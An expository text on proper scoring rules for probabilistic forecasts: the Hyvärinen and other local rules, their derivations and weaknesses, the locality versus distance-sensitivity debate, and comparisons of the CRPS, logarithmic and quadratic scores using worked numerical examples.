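Suppose k(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so that high values are more likely to enter the data. The slope of log k is then 1 − k(x). If the recorded values are 0, 1 and 2, their mean is 1, and subtracting the average slope at these values, 0.296, gives an estimate of 0.704.

The estimate is unbiased but generally less precise than maximum likelihood. In large samples, the ratio of its variance to that of maximum likelihood is Var[a′(X)] × Var[X], which is never below 1 and equals 1 only for normal distributions. For the density proportional to exp(−x⁴), where θ is 0, the ratio is 1.37, so the Hyvärinen estimate needs 37% more data for the same precision. Parry and colleagues describe an alternative that applies the score to the sum of the observations and behaves better, but it requires integrals to compute the density of that sum.

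The same approach works if a neural network supplies log w(x). When x has several components, the score adds up the curvatures and half the squared slopes over all of them. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of fitting "score matching", where "score" means the slope of the log density. Waghmare and Ziegel attribute part of the success of diffusion models, which generate images, audio and video, to better methods for score matching.

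### Integration by parts and propriety

Suppose a forecaster believes Q, with density q, and let v = q′/q be the slope of log q. The expected score of a report P is ∫q(u′ + ½u²)dx. Integrating the first term by parts gives

∫qu′dx = [qu] − ∫q′u dx,

where [qu] is the difference between the values of qu at the two ends of the range. If qu vanishes at both ends, the right-hand side is −∫quv dx, because q′ = qv. The expected score is therefore

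S(P, Q) = ½∫q(u − v)²dx − ½∫qv²dx.

The second term does not involve the report. The first term is zero only if u = v, meaning that log p and log q have the same slope everywhere. They then differ by a constant, which must be zero because both densities integrate to 1. So the Hyvärinen score is strictly proper when the density is positive throughout and the end terms vanish. Computing the expected score requires a single integral, as for the logarithmic score.

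### Even orders and odd orders

To find all rules of this kind, Parry and colleagues extend the variational argument for Bernardo's theorem. They change an honest report p by a small function δ with total area zero, which also changes p′ by δ′, p″ by δ″ and so on. If sₖ is the slope of s with respect to the k-th derivative of the density, the expected penalty changes by

∫p[s₀δ + s₁δ′ + … + sₘδ⁽ᵐ⁾]dx.

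Repeated integration by parts moves the derivatives off δ. If the end terms vanish, this leaves

∫δ[ps₀ − (ps₁)′ + (ps₂)″ − …]dx.

This must be zero for every permitted δ, so the bracket must be constant in x. At order 0 the bracket is ps₀, and requiring it to be constant gives the logarithmic score.

The condition is linear in s, so every solution is a multiple of the logarithmic score plus a rule for which the bracket is zero. When the bracket is zero, a small change to an honest report has no first-order effect on the expected score, even if it changes the total area under the density. Parry and colleagues call such a rule a key local rule and prove that multiplying the density by a constant never changes its score. Any rule without a logarithmic part, whatever its order, can therefore be evaluated without the normalising constant.

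Each key local rule comes from a function φ of x, the density and its first t derivatives that doubles when the density and all those derivatives double. The rule is

φ₀ − (φ₁)′ + (φ₂)″ − … ± (φₜ)⁽ᵗ⁾,

where φₖ is the slope of φ with respect to the k-th derivative. Choosing φ = −½(p′)²/p gives φ₀ = ½(p′/p)² and φ₁ = −p′/p, and the result is the Hyvärinen score. The rule is proper if φ is concave and the end terms vanish, as with the function that generates a separable Bregman score.

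Differentiating φₜ another t times produces derivatives up to order 2t, so there are rules of order 2, 4, 6 and so on. The highest derivative drops out only if φ is linear in p⁽ᵗ⁾. In that case, Parry and colleagues show that another φ with at most t − 1 derivatives generates the same rule, whose order is then at most 2t − 2. Repeating this step excludes every odd order, so no proper rule uses the slope of the density without also using its curvature.

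### All the proper rules of order 2

Ehm and Gneiting describe the rules of order 2 explicitly. They start from a function K(x, u) of the outcome and the slope of the log density. The corresponding rule is

S(P, y) = c log p(y) + K − uK_u − K_xu − u′K_uu,

where c is a constant, subscripts denote partial derivatives, and everything is evaluated at x = y and u = u(y). The rule's self-expected score is the integral of c log p + K, weighted by p. The rule is proper if this integral is a concave function of the forecast, and c ≤ 0 with K concave in u is enough to guarantee that. Conversely, every sufficiently smooth proper rule of order 2 has this form, provided that it grows no faster than a power of its arguments.

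Setting K = 0 and c = −1 gives the logarithmic score, and K = −½u² with c = 0 gives the Hyvärinen score. Parry and colleagues had reached an equivalent formula, but left conditions at the ends of the range to be checked separately. Ehm and Gneiting specify a class of densities for which the terms at the ends of the range always vanish. These densities are positive everywhere, have four continuous derivatives, and fall towards zero faster than any power of x. The ratios from p′/p to p⁗/p must also grow no faster than some power of x. Normal and logistic distributions and their finite mixtures qualify. The Student t distribution is excluded because its tails are too heavy, and the Laplace distribution because its density has a corner at the peak.

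### Conditions and weaknesses

When an end term does not vanish, the Hyvärinen score can reward misreporting. An exponential forecast with mean μ, often used for waiting times, has density e^(−x/μ)/μ for positive x, so its log density has slope −1/μ and no curvature. Its score is 1/(2μ²) whatever the outcome, and a forecaster can always improve it by reporting a larger mean.

Parry and colleagues give a version for positive outcomes, which amounts to applying the Hyvärinen score to the logarithm of the outcome. Apart from a constant, it is

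y²[p″(y)/p(y) − ½(p′(y)/p(y))²] + 2y p′(y)/p(y).

For the exponential forecast this equals y²/(2μ²) − 2y/μ. If the outcomes are exponential with mean m, the expected score is (m/μ − 1)² − 1, which is smallest at μ = m. The repair also shows that the Hyvärinen score depends on the scale of measurement. Taking logarithms of the outcome adds the same amount to every forecast's logarithmic score, but it can change which forecast has the better Hyvärinen score.

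Densities that reach zero inside the range cause another problem. Ehm and Gneiting adapt an example by the statistician Peter Huber, in which g(x) = x⁵e⁻ˣ/120 for positive x and the forecast is

p(x) = αg(x) for x ≥ 0, and (1 − α)g(−x) for x < 0.

Here α is the probability of a positive outcome. It multiplies the density at every positive outcome, so it cancels from p′/p and p″/p. Two forecasts that differ only in α, such as α = 0.5 and α = 0.99, therefore get the same Hyvärinen score at every outcome. The score is still proper here, but not strictly proper.

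The Hyvärinen score can come close to this failure even when the densities are positive everywhere. Suppose the true density is an equal mixture of two normal densities with standard deviation 1, centred at −5 and 5. A forecast that has the same two peaks but gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected logarithmic score 0.51 worse than the truth, but its expected Hyvärinen score is only about 0.000008 worse. The slopes of the two log densities differ noticeably only between the peaks, where outcomes almost never fall. Waghmare and Ziegel report that Koehler and colleagues (2022) related the precision of Hyvärinen estimates to the isoperimetric constant, which measures how easily a distribution splits into large parts with little probability between them.

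Ehm and Gneiting also warn that the score is sensitive to outliers because it contains the squared slope of the log density. They propose K = −log cosh u, whose size grows only linearly for large u. The table compares the resulting log cosh score with two others for the Heathrow forecast of 15°C with a standard deviation of 2°C.

| Outcome | Logarithmic | Hyvärinen | Log cosh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15°C | 1.61 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
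| 17°C | 2.11 | −0.125 | −0.086 |
| 25°C | 14.1 | 2.88 | 0.65 |
| 35°C | 51.6 | 12.3 | 0.69 |

For normal forecasts, the Hyvärinen and logarithmic scores both grow with the squared error, but the Hyvärinen score divides it by 2σ⁴ and the logarithmic score by 2σ². A few narrow forecasts that miss can therefore dominate an average Hyvärinen score. The log cosh penalty, by contrast, levels off at log 2, about 0.69. Ehm and Gneiting smoothed a raw weather ensemble into normal forecasts, and the mean score of these forecasts was about 11,400 under their doubled Hyvärinen score and 0.23 under log cosh.

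### Probabilities of neighbouring outcomes

Categories and counts have no derivatives, so Dawid and colleagues use neighbouring outcomes instead. The user links certain pairs of outcomes, and the score may depend on the probability of the observed outcome and of those linked to it. For counts, the natural links join each number to the next. One of the simplest rules of this type is

S(P, x) = ½(pₓ₊₁/pₓ)² − pₓ/pₓ₋₁,

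without the last term when x = 0. It contains only ratios of probabilities, so the normalising constant cancels.

The rule is proper because an honest report minimises every term of the expected score. If outcomes follow probabilities qₓ and vₓ = pₓ₊₁/pₓ, the expected score is the sum of ½qₓvₓ² − qₓ₊₁vₓ over all x. Each term is smallest at vₓ = qₓ₊₁/qₓ, which is the ratio an honest report gives.

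A rule can use neighbouring outcomes without rewarding near misses. In the river example, with links from low to medium and from medium to high, the penalties when the river is low are 0.32 for forecast A, 0.02 for B and 0.125 for C. Forecast B, which the ranked probability score put last, does best here because it gave "medium" the least probability, even though it put 0.4 on "high".

Dawid and colleagues apply such rules to estimating the number of fish in a lake. Someone catches one fish at a time, tags it if it is new, and puts it back. After c catches from N fish, the number of times a given fish has been caught is approximately Poisson with mean θ = c/N. Nobody knows how many fish were never caught, so the data follow a Poisson distribution restricted to counts of 1 or more, and maximum likelihood requires a numerical search. Removing the link between 0 and 1, and giving the pair (x,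 x + 1) a weight of (x + 1)², leads to the explicit estimate

θ̃ = (c − f₁)/n,

where n is the number of different fish caught and f₁ is the number caught exactly once. Suppose 100 catches produce 50 fish caught once, 16 caught twice and 6 caught three times. Then θ̃ = 50/72 = 0.694, which puts the population at 144. Maximum likelihood gives 143. Keeping only the link between 1 and 2 gives Zelterman's estimate, 2f₂/f₁ = 0.64, or 156 fish. It ignores any fish caught three or more times, which makes it more robust.

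The approach saves the most computation when outcomes have many components. For a black-and-white image of 100 pixels, the normalising constant is a sum over about 10³⁰ possible images. If the links join images that differ in one pixel, the score needs only the probability of each pixel's colour given the other 99, which can be computed from the weights of two images. Adding up the logarithmic scores of these conditional forecasts gives the pseudo-likelihood that Besag introduced in 1975, and adding up their Brier scores gives Hyvärinen's ratio matching. Both are strictly proper if every image has a positive probability.

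The theory closely parallels the continuous case. Dawid and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the links, every smooth local proper rule is a multiple of the logarithmic score plus terms that depend only on ratios of probabilities within groups of linked outcomes. With no links, the condition is that there are more than two outcomes, as in Bernardo's theorem. In *Extensive scoring rules*, Parry (2016) extends local rules to outcomes with several components and constructs rules whose scores add up across independent outcomes, as logarithmic scores do.

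### Comparing Bayesian models with improper priors

Bayesians often compare two models by their Bayes factor, the ratio of the densities that the models, before being fitted to any data, assign to the whole dataset. Its logarithm is the difference between the models' logarithmic scores. The Bayes factor is not well defined if a prior is improper, meaning that the area under it is infinite. For example, if all values of a mean θ are equally plausible under the prior, the prior has a constant density c, and c could be any positive number.

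The five Heathrow readings of 12, 14, 15, 16 and 18°C illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the standard deviation is known to be 2°C. Model 1 fixes the mean at 14°C, and model 2 has an unknown mean with prior density c. The Bayes factor in favour of model 2 is 4.19c. With c = 1 the data favour model 2 by about 4 to 1, and with c = 0.01 they favour model 1 by about 24 to 1.

*Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* replaces the logarithmic score with the Hyvärinen score, from which c cancels. For normal models with a known variance σ² and p unknown coefficients with flat priors, the score of n observations is

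R/(2σ⁴) − (n − p)/σ²,

where R is the sum of squared residuals. Model 1 has R = 25 and p = 0, so it scores −0.469. Model 2 has R = 20 and p = 1, so it scores −0.375, and model 1 is preferred whatever the value of c. In other Bayesian models, the score equals the posterior average of the Hyvärinen score of p(y | θ), plus half the posterior variance of the slope of log p(y | θ). The integral over parameters remains, but draws from the posterior are enough to estimate it.

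This version does not reliably find the true model, even with unlimited data. When σ² is known, it ranks models by R/σ² + 2p, as Akaike's information criterion does. If the simpler of two models is true and the other adds one unnecessary parameter, the larger model scores better about 16% of the time at any sample size.

The proposed remedy is to forecast each observation from the earlier ones and add up the scores. This gives the same total as scoring all the data jointly for the logarithmic score, but not for the Hyvärinen score. If both models are true and one has an extra parameter, the sequential score favours the simpler one by a margin that grows like log n/(2σ²). The log Bayes factor with proper priors grows like ½ log n here. The paper's analysis indicates the same growth when the variance is unknown. The sequential score can still choose a false model if that model is simpler and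 its squared errors in the mean accumulate more slowly than log n.

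## Should a score ignore the probabilities of what did not happen

Local rules avoid integrals over other outcomes, but that saving does not show that they grade forecasts well. The argument that they do has three steps:

- We should judge a forecast by what happened.
- What happened tests only the probability that the forecaster gave to it.
- Probabilities that the outcome did not test should not affect the score.

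Bernardo makes this argument briefly when he remarks that only the probability near the true value counts. In *Understanding forecast verification statistics*, Mason (2008) argues similarly for weather forecasts that, because a probability indicates how likely an outcome is, it is consistent to verify the forecast only on the probability of the outcome that occurred.

Few people dispute the first step, but the second is easier to question. If a river gauge reads low, we also know that the river was not high. In the earlier example, forecast A was (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for low, medium and high, and forecast B was (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). A gave "not high" a probability of 0.9 and B gave it only 0.6, so A was better at predicting that the river would not be high.

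A defender of locality can reply that B did better on the remaining question, which is whether the river was low given that it was not high. A's conditional probability of low was 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and B's was 0.5/0.6 = 0.833. The logarithmic penalties for the two questions are 0.105 + 0.588 for A and 0.511 + 0.182 for B, and both sums are 0.693. The probability of "high" therefore does enter the logarithmic score, but B's larger penalty on the first question is offset by its smaller penalty on the second. The ranked probability score has no such cancellation, because it scores the probability at each threshold separately, without conditioning on the outcomes at the others.

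Whether the two forecasts should tie depends on the purpose of the score. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) connects locality with the likelihood principle, which holds that an observation affects the comparison of rival hypotheses only through the probability each gave to it. Suppose A and B come from two models that an analyst considers equally likely. Both gave the observed outcome, "low", a probability of 0.5, so by Bayes' theorem the models remain equally likely. The observation therefore gives the analyst no reason to favour A's model, even though A has the better ranked probability score.

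This is a good reason to use a local rule for inference, but the likelihood principle concerns which model is right, not which forecast was more useful. Bernardo and Smith, whom Bickel quotes in support of locality, limit their claim to a scientist with "a pure inference problem". García Carrasco (1984), in *The quadratic scoring rule as a basis for experiment comparison*, recommends the non-local quadratic rule for many real problems that are not purely inferential.

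Local scores also appeal because they seem fair. In some university courses, students state a probability for each of four possible answers. Under the quadratic score, a student who gives the right answer 0.27 and splits the rest equally has a penalty of −0.29. One who gives it 0.40 and puts 0.60 on a single wrong answer has a penalty of −0.28, which is slightly worse. Bickel rescored five years of Stanford exams and found that, on a typical question, the quadratic score would have ranked about 6% of students below someone who had given the right answer a lower probability, and the spherical score about 8%.

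### Near misses and decisions

People also use forecasts to make decisions, and probability placed on a near miss can then be valuable. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, uses a theorem by Schervish to connect scores with decisions for a single yes-or-no event. Suppose that protection against a flood costs c, an unprotected flood costs 1, and the user buys protection if the forecast probability p exceeds c. If a flood comes and p was too low, the avoidable loss is 1 − c. If no flood comes and p was high enough to trigger protection, the avoidable loss is c. A user who does not yet know c can average these losses with a weight w(c):

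S(p, flood) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c)w(c)dc and S(p, no flood) = ∫₀ᵖ c w(c)dc.

Setting w(c) = 2 gives the Brier score, and w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the logarithmic score. Levinstein concludes that the right rule for a person depends on the decisions they expect to face.

When outcomes have an order, many decisions depend on thresholds. One user of the river forecast closes a footpath if the water rises above low, and another moves livestock if it rises above medium. Adding the Brier scores for these two thresholds gives the ranked probability score, which was 0.26 for A and 0.41 for B. The forecasts were equally good for the footpath, but A was better for the livestock because it gave "high" a probability of only 0.1.

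Staël von Holstein defined sensitivity to distance around 1970. At each threshold, a forecast puts some probability on the wrong side, away from the outcome. One forecast is more distant from the outcome than another if its wrong-side probability is at least as large at every threshold and larger at some. A scoring rule is sensitive to distance if the more distant forecast always gets the worse score. The ranked probability score has this property because it is the sum of the squared wrong-side probabilities.

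No strictly local rule can be sensitive to distance when there are three or more ordered outcomes. Suppose forecast A gives "low", "medium" and "high" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, forecast B gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the outcome is "low". A rule that is sensitive to distance must score B worse, because B put more probability on "high", the outcome furthest from "low". A strictly local rule must score the two equally, because both gave "low" the same probability. Rules that also use the slope and curvature of a density at the outcome have the same limitation, since two densities can be identical near the outcome and differ further away.

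A scoring rule can be sensitive to distance and still be strictly proper. In *Sensitivity to distance and baseline distributions in forecast evaluation*, Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009) construct large families of strictly proper rules that take account of the order of outcomes. These rules can also measure a forecast against a baseline distribution that the user chooses, such as the historical frequencies.

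### Mason, and Winkler and Jose

Mason reports that locality is now widely seen as undesirable, because giving credit for near misses is appealing and because local scores get worse as the number of categories grows. A forecast that gives every category equal probability has a logarithmic penalty of 1.10 with three categories and 1.79 with six. Mason replies that a forecast with more categories is presented as more informative, so the larger penalty may be justified if the forecast is not also sharper.

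Mason argues against rewarding near misses by comparing two forecasts for three ordered categories, (0.52, 0.33, 0.15) and (0.50, 0.45, 0.05). If the first category occurs, the ranked probability scores are 0.2529 and 0.2525, so the forecast that gave the outcome less probability does better. But the second forecast put 0.02 less on the correct category and 0.10 less on the furthest one, and a user who fears the third category might well prefer it. Mason accepts that locality may not be desirable in every context.

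Ehm and Gneiting consider it unclear whether locality or sensitivity to distance is more compelling, citing Mason's article and a 2008 comment by Winkler and Jose. The comment was on *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008), so it was not part of a direct exchange with Mason. That paper applies the energy score to forecasts of surface winds and notes two practical advantages, that the score has the same units as the observed variable and that it allows direct comparison between probabilistic and single-value forecasts.

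### Du's objection to the CRPS

In *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Hailiang Du argues that non-local rules can reward forecasts that gave the outcome almost no probability. Du calls a rule "implausible" if, for any ratio r above 1, one forecast can score worse than another despite giving the outcome r times the density. The quadratic, spherical and energy scores and the CRPS are all implausible in this sense, but the logarithmic score is not, because a higher density at the outcome always improves it.

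The problem with the CRPS is that any forecast scores best when the outcome is its median, even if the forecast density there is close to zero. For a fixed forecast F, the slope of the CRPS as the outcome y changes is 2F(y) − 1, which is zero at the median, where F(y) = ½.

For example, suppose a cold front may reach Heathrow. One forecaster expects about 10°C if it does and 20°C if it does not, and issues an equal mixture of two normal distributions with those means and standard deviations of 1°C. Another issues the same mixture but with means of 15°C and 25°C. The temperature turns out to be 15°C.

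| Forecast | Density at 15°C | Logarithmic | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks at 10°C and 20°C | 0.0000015 | 13.4 | 2.22 |
| Peaks at 15°C and 25°C | 0.199 | 1.61 | 2.62 |

The CRPS favours the first forecast, although the second gave the outcome over 100,000 times as much density.

The reply is that the CRPS scores the probability a forecast gives to "at most x" at every threshold x. The first forecast gave a probability of about one half for thresholds between 10°C and 20°C, and the second did so between 15°C and 25°C. Both ranges are about 10°C wide, and outside its own range each forecast gave the correct answer a probability close to 1. The mean distance from the outcome was 5.0°C for the first forecast and 5.4°C for the second, so the first was no worse for a user whose losses grow in proportion to the error in degrees. But it would have badly misled a user who needed to know whether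 15°C was a realistic possibility.

Du also uses this kind of example to question the claim that the CRPS rewards probability placed near the outcome. The second forecast had half its probability within a few degrees of 15°C, while the first had almost none. Staël von Holstein's definition does not rank the two, because the first has more probability on the wrong side at some thresholds and the second has more at others, so sensitivity to distance is a weaker property than its name suggests. As Du notes, Staël von Holstein recognised that the definition was restrictive.

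The objection matters in practice when a model cannot produce the right forecast. Suppose temperatures are always close to 15°C, and a modeller can shift the two peaks but not merge them. Minimising the CRPS centres the forecast on 15°C, so every outcome falls in the gap between the peaks. Minimising the logarithmic score puts one of the peaks at 15°C. Minimising either score would give a single narrow peak at 15°C if the model allowed it, so propriety is not a reason to prefer one rule over the other.

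The quadratic score is harder to defend in another of Du's examples. One forecast is normal with mean −3 and standard deviation 0.5, and the other is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. If the outcome is −5, the first forecast is closer and gives the outcome about 50 billion times the density. Yet the quadratic score penalizes the first forecast more, with 0.56 against 0.28 for the second. Both densities at the outcome are close to zero, so the score depends almost entirely on ∫p(x)²dx, which is larger for the narrower forecast. The CRPS ranks the two sensibly, with a penalty of 1.72 for the first and 7.44 for the second.

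Du also objects that non-local rules can reverse their ranking of forecasts when the variable changes scale. Wind power, for example, depends on the cube of wind speed. Suppose two forecasters predict single speeds of 8 and 12 metres per second and the actual speed is 10.2. The CRPS of a single value is its absolute error, so the forecast of 12 is better, with an error of 1.8 against 2.2. If the speeds are cubed, the forecast of 8 is better, with an error of 549 against 667. Such a change never reverses a ranking under the logarithmic score. A supporter of the CRPS can answer that errors in speed and errors in power matter to different people, who should each score the quantity they care about.

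### Infinite penalties

The logarithmic penalty is infinite if the forecaster gave the outcome a probability of zero. Bolin and Wallin report that the economist Reinhard Selten (1998) called the rule "hypersensitive". Suppose an event has a true probability of one in a million and a forecaster says zero. The expected logarithmic penalty is infinite, although few decisions would depend on the difference between the two probabilities. Forecasting zero instead of the true probability raises the expected Brier penalty by only 10⁻¹².

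Selten also proposed a condition called neutrality, described in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007). It requires the expected loss from reporting p instead of the true q to equal the expected loss from reporting q instead of the true p. Selten proved that only the quadratic score satisfies it. Under the logarithmic score, the loss is 1.61 for reporting 0.01 when the true probability is 0.5, but 0.64 for reporting 0.5 when the true probability is 0.01. Under the Brier score, the loss is 0.24 in both cases.

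Gambling provides one answer to both criticisms. Suppose a gambler divides all their wealth among the possible outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities, at odds that are fair given the true probabilities. If an event's true probability is 0.5 and the gambler's forecast is 0.01, each bet multiplies their wealth by 0.02 or 1.98 with equal probability, and the average change in the logarithm of wealth is −1.61. If the true probability is 0.01 and the forecast is 0.5, the average change is −0.64. These losses have exactly the same asymmetry as the logarithmic score. A gambler who puts nothing on the outcome that occurs loses everything. Someone who does not reinvest all their wealth in this way has less reason to accept the asymmetry.

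A second answer is that a forecaster should not say zero. Bickel appeals to Cromwell's rule, the Bayesian advice never to give a possibility zero probability, because no later evidence could then raise it. A small positive probability avoids most of the penalty. If the forecaster in the one-in-a-million example says one in a billion, the expected extra penalty is only about 0.000006. In Bickel's course, students who receive an infinite penalty on a test must drop the class or fail it, but they may choose a small number in advance to replace any zeros.

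Both local and non-local rules can give unbounded penalties. For a normal forecast, Bolin and Wallin note that the logarithmic penalty grows with the square of the error and the CRPS grows in proportion to the error, so a single extreme outcome can dominate an average of either. For a Laplace forecast, both grow in proportion to the error. In one of their examples, two models predict two variables, and both miss the second variable badly. The first model is right about the first variable and ten times as precise as the other model, but it scores worse overall under both rules because its miss on the second variable is slightly worse.

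### Easy and hard cases in an average

A weather service usually averages scores over days that differ in how predictable they are, and an average CRPS gives more weight to the less predictable days. Suppose temperatures have a standard deviation of 1°C on half the days (the easy days) and 5°C on the other half (the hard days). Forecaster E is perfect on the hard days, but on the easy days the forecast mean is off by 1°C, a full standard deviation. Forecaster H is perfect on the easy days, but on the hard days the forecast mean is off by 2.5°C, half a standard deviation. The table gives each forecaster's expected extra penalty compared with a perfect forecaster, averaged over all days.

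| Rule | E, wrong on easy days | H, wrong on hard days |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.250 | 0.062 |
| CRPS | 0.135 | 0.174 |
| Scaled CRPS | 0.120 | 0.031 |

The CRPS favours E because H's errors are larger in degrees, whereas the logarithmic score favours H because E's errors are larger relative to what was achievable. Bolin and Wallin's scaled CRPS also favours H, so anyone who objects to the CRPS's weighting can avoid it without adopting a local rule.

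The weighting matters in spatial statistics, where analysts often test a model by predicting each location from the others. Isolated locations are the hardest to predict, so an average CRPS depends most on them. A common remedy is to divide a model's score by that of a reference forecast, but the resulting skill scores are generally improper. Bolin and Wallin accept that the CRPS's weighting can be an advantage for users who care more about the highly variable cases. An energy supplier that pays for each degree of error is an example.

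### Closeness to the truth in epistemology

Philosophers face a similar question about the accuracy of beliefs. Suppose two people each give a probability of 0.5 to the solar system having eight planets. The first gives the remaining 0.5 to nine planets, and the second gives it to twenty. The logarithmic and Brier scores rate them equally, but many people would say that the first person is closer to the truth. The ranked probability score gives the first person 0.25 and the second 3.

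The measures that Levinstein describes average a yes-or-no score over a set of propositions. If the set contains only claims about the exact number of planets, closeness to the true number does not affect the score. If it also contains claims such as "there are at most ten planets", the first person scores better. The choice of propositions can therefore matter as much as the choice of rule. The version of the logarithmic score in this literature is also a sum of this kind, so it is non-local when there are more than two alternatives.

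According to Levinstein, philosophers who think that one measure is objectively correct usually choose the Brier score. McCutcheon remarks that the logarithmic rule has gained less support among formal epistemologists than one might expect. The Brier score is an awkward compromise because it is non-local but not sensitive to distance.

The Brier score can also penalise learning. Suppose the river is low and someone's beliefs are (1/7, 3/7, 3/7), with low first and high last. On learning that the river is not high, the person correctly updates to (1/4, 3/4, 0). This raises the probability of the truth and eliminates a false alternative, but the Brier penalty rises from 1.10 to 1.125, while the logarithmic penalty falls from 1.95 to 1.39.

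The ranked probability score can get worse in a similar way. If a person with beliefs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) learns that the river is not medium, the beliefs become (0.25, 0, 0.75) and the penalty rises from 0.90 to 1.125. Someone who values closeness can defend this result, because much of the probability has moved from a near alternative to a distant one. That defence does not apply to the Brier example. On Levinstein's practical view, whether closeness should count depends on which decisions the beliefs will guide.

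### Whether the choice changes rankings

Ehm and Gneiting tested local and non-local rules on 23,691 forecasts of surface temperature in the Pacific Northwest from April to June 2000, made 48 hours ahead. They compared two ways of correcting a five-member weather ensemble. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) is the single-normal method mentioned earlier, and Bayesian model averaging (BMA) issues a weighted mixture of normal distributions, one for each member.

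| Rule | BMA | EMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2.502 | 2.486 |
| Hyvärinen | −0.113 | −0.118 |
| Log cosh | −0.0572 | −0.0595 |
| Quadratic | −0.101 | −0.103 |
| Spherical | −0.319 | −0.320 |

All five rules give EMOS a slightly better score than the other method, and give both methods much better scores than a normal distribution fitted to the uncorrected ensemble. Ehm and Gneiting add that, in their experience, local and non-local rules generally give comparable results. The comparison is limited, however, because it covers only two methods and neither non-local rule is sensitive to distance.

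Studies of people found similar results, with more exceptions. Bickel's 2007 paper reports rank correlations, which equal 1 when two rules put everyone in the same order. In an experiment by Staël von Holstein, 72 people forecast share prices in ten sessions, and the correlation between the quadratic and logarithmic rankings ranged from 0.768 to 0.938. Among 1,030 Stanford students, it was between 0.906 and 0.999 on individual questions and 0.991 for total exam scores. The choice of rule can still matter to individuals when the correlation is high. Bickel found that replacing the logarithmic score with the quadratic or spherical score would have moved about 10% of students down the ranking by about 7.5%.

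In a simulation by Bolin and Wallin, the logarithmic score and the CRPS ranked two forecasters in opposite orders, but this disagreement cannot persist in the long run. Outcomes were normal with mean 0 and a variance of 4/7 on most occasions and 4 on the rest. A "climatological" forecaster always issued the overall mixture of the two distributions, and a "confident" one always issued the narrower distribution. Over 2,000 observations, the logarithmic score favoured the climatological forecaster, while the CRPS favoured the confident one (0.54 against 0.55, where lower is better). Because each forecaster repeated a single forecast and the outcomes as a whole follow the climatological distribution, any strictly proper rule must eventually favour the climatological forecaster. The exact expected CRPS is 0.531 for the climatological forecaster and 0.533 for the confident one.

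Du gives an example of a reversal that does persist. Outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both forecasters have the right mean, but one overstates the standard deviation by some factor and the other understates it by the same factor. The table gives the expected scores for a factor of 2.

| Rule | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 0.5 | Better forecast |
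|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.737 | 2.226 | Wide |
| Quadratic | −0.216 | −0.149 | Wide |
| Spherical | −0.475 | −0.475 | Tie |
| CRPS | 0.656 | 0.610 | Narrow |

This disagreement arises because neither forecast is correct, and propriety guarantees only that a correct forecast would beat both. More data would not remove it, because these are expected scores. The quadratic score is non-local but agrees with the logarithmic score, so the rules do not split by locality. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes the narrow forecast for outcomes several of its standard deviations from the mean, while the CRPS penalizes it for the same outcomes roughly in proportion to their distance.
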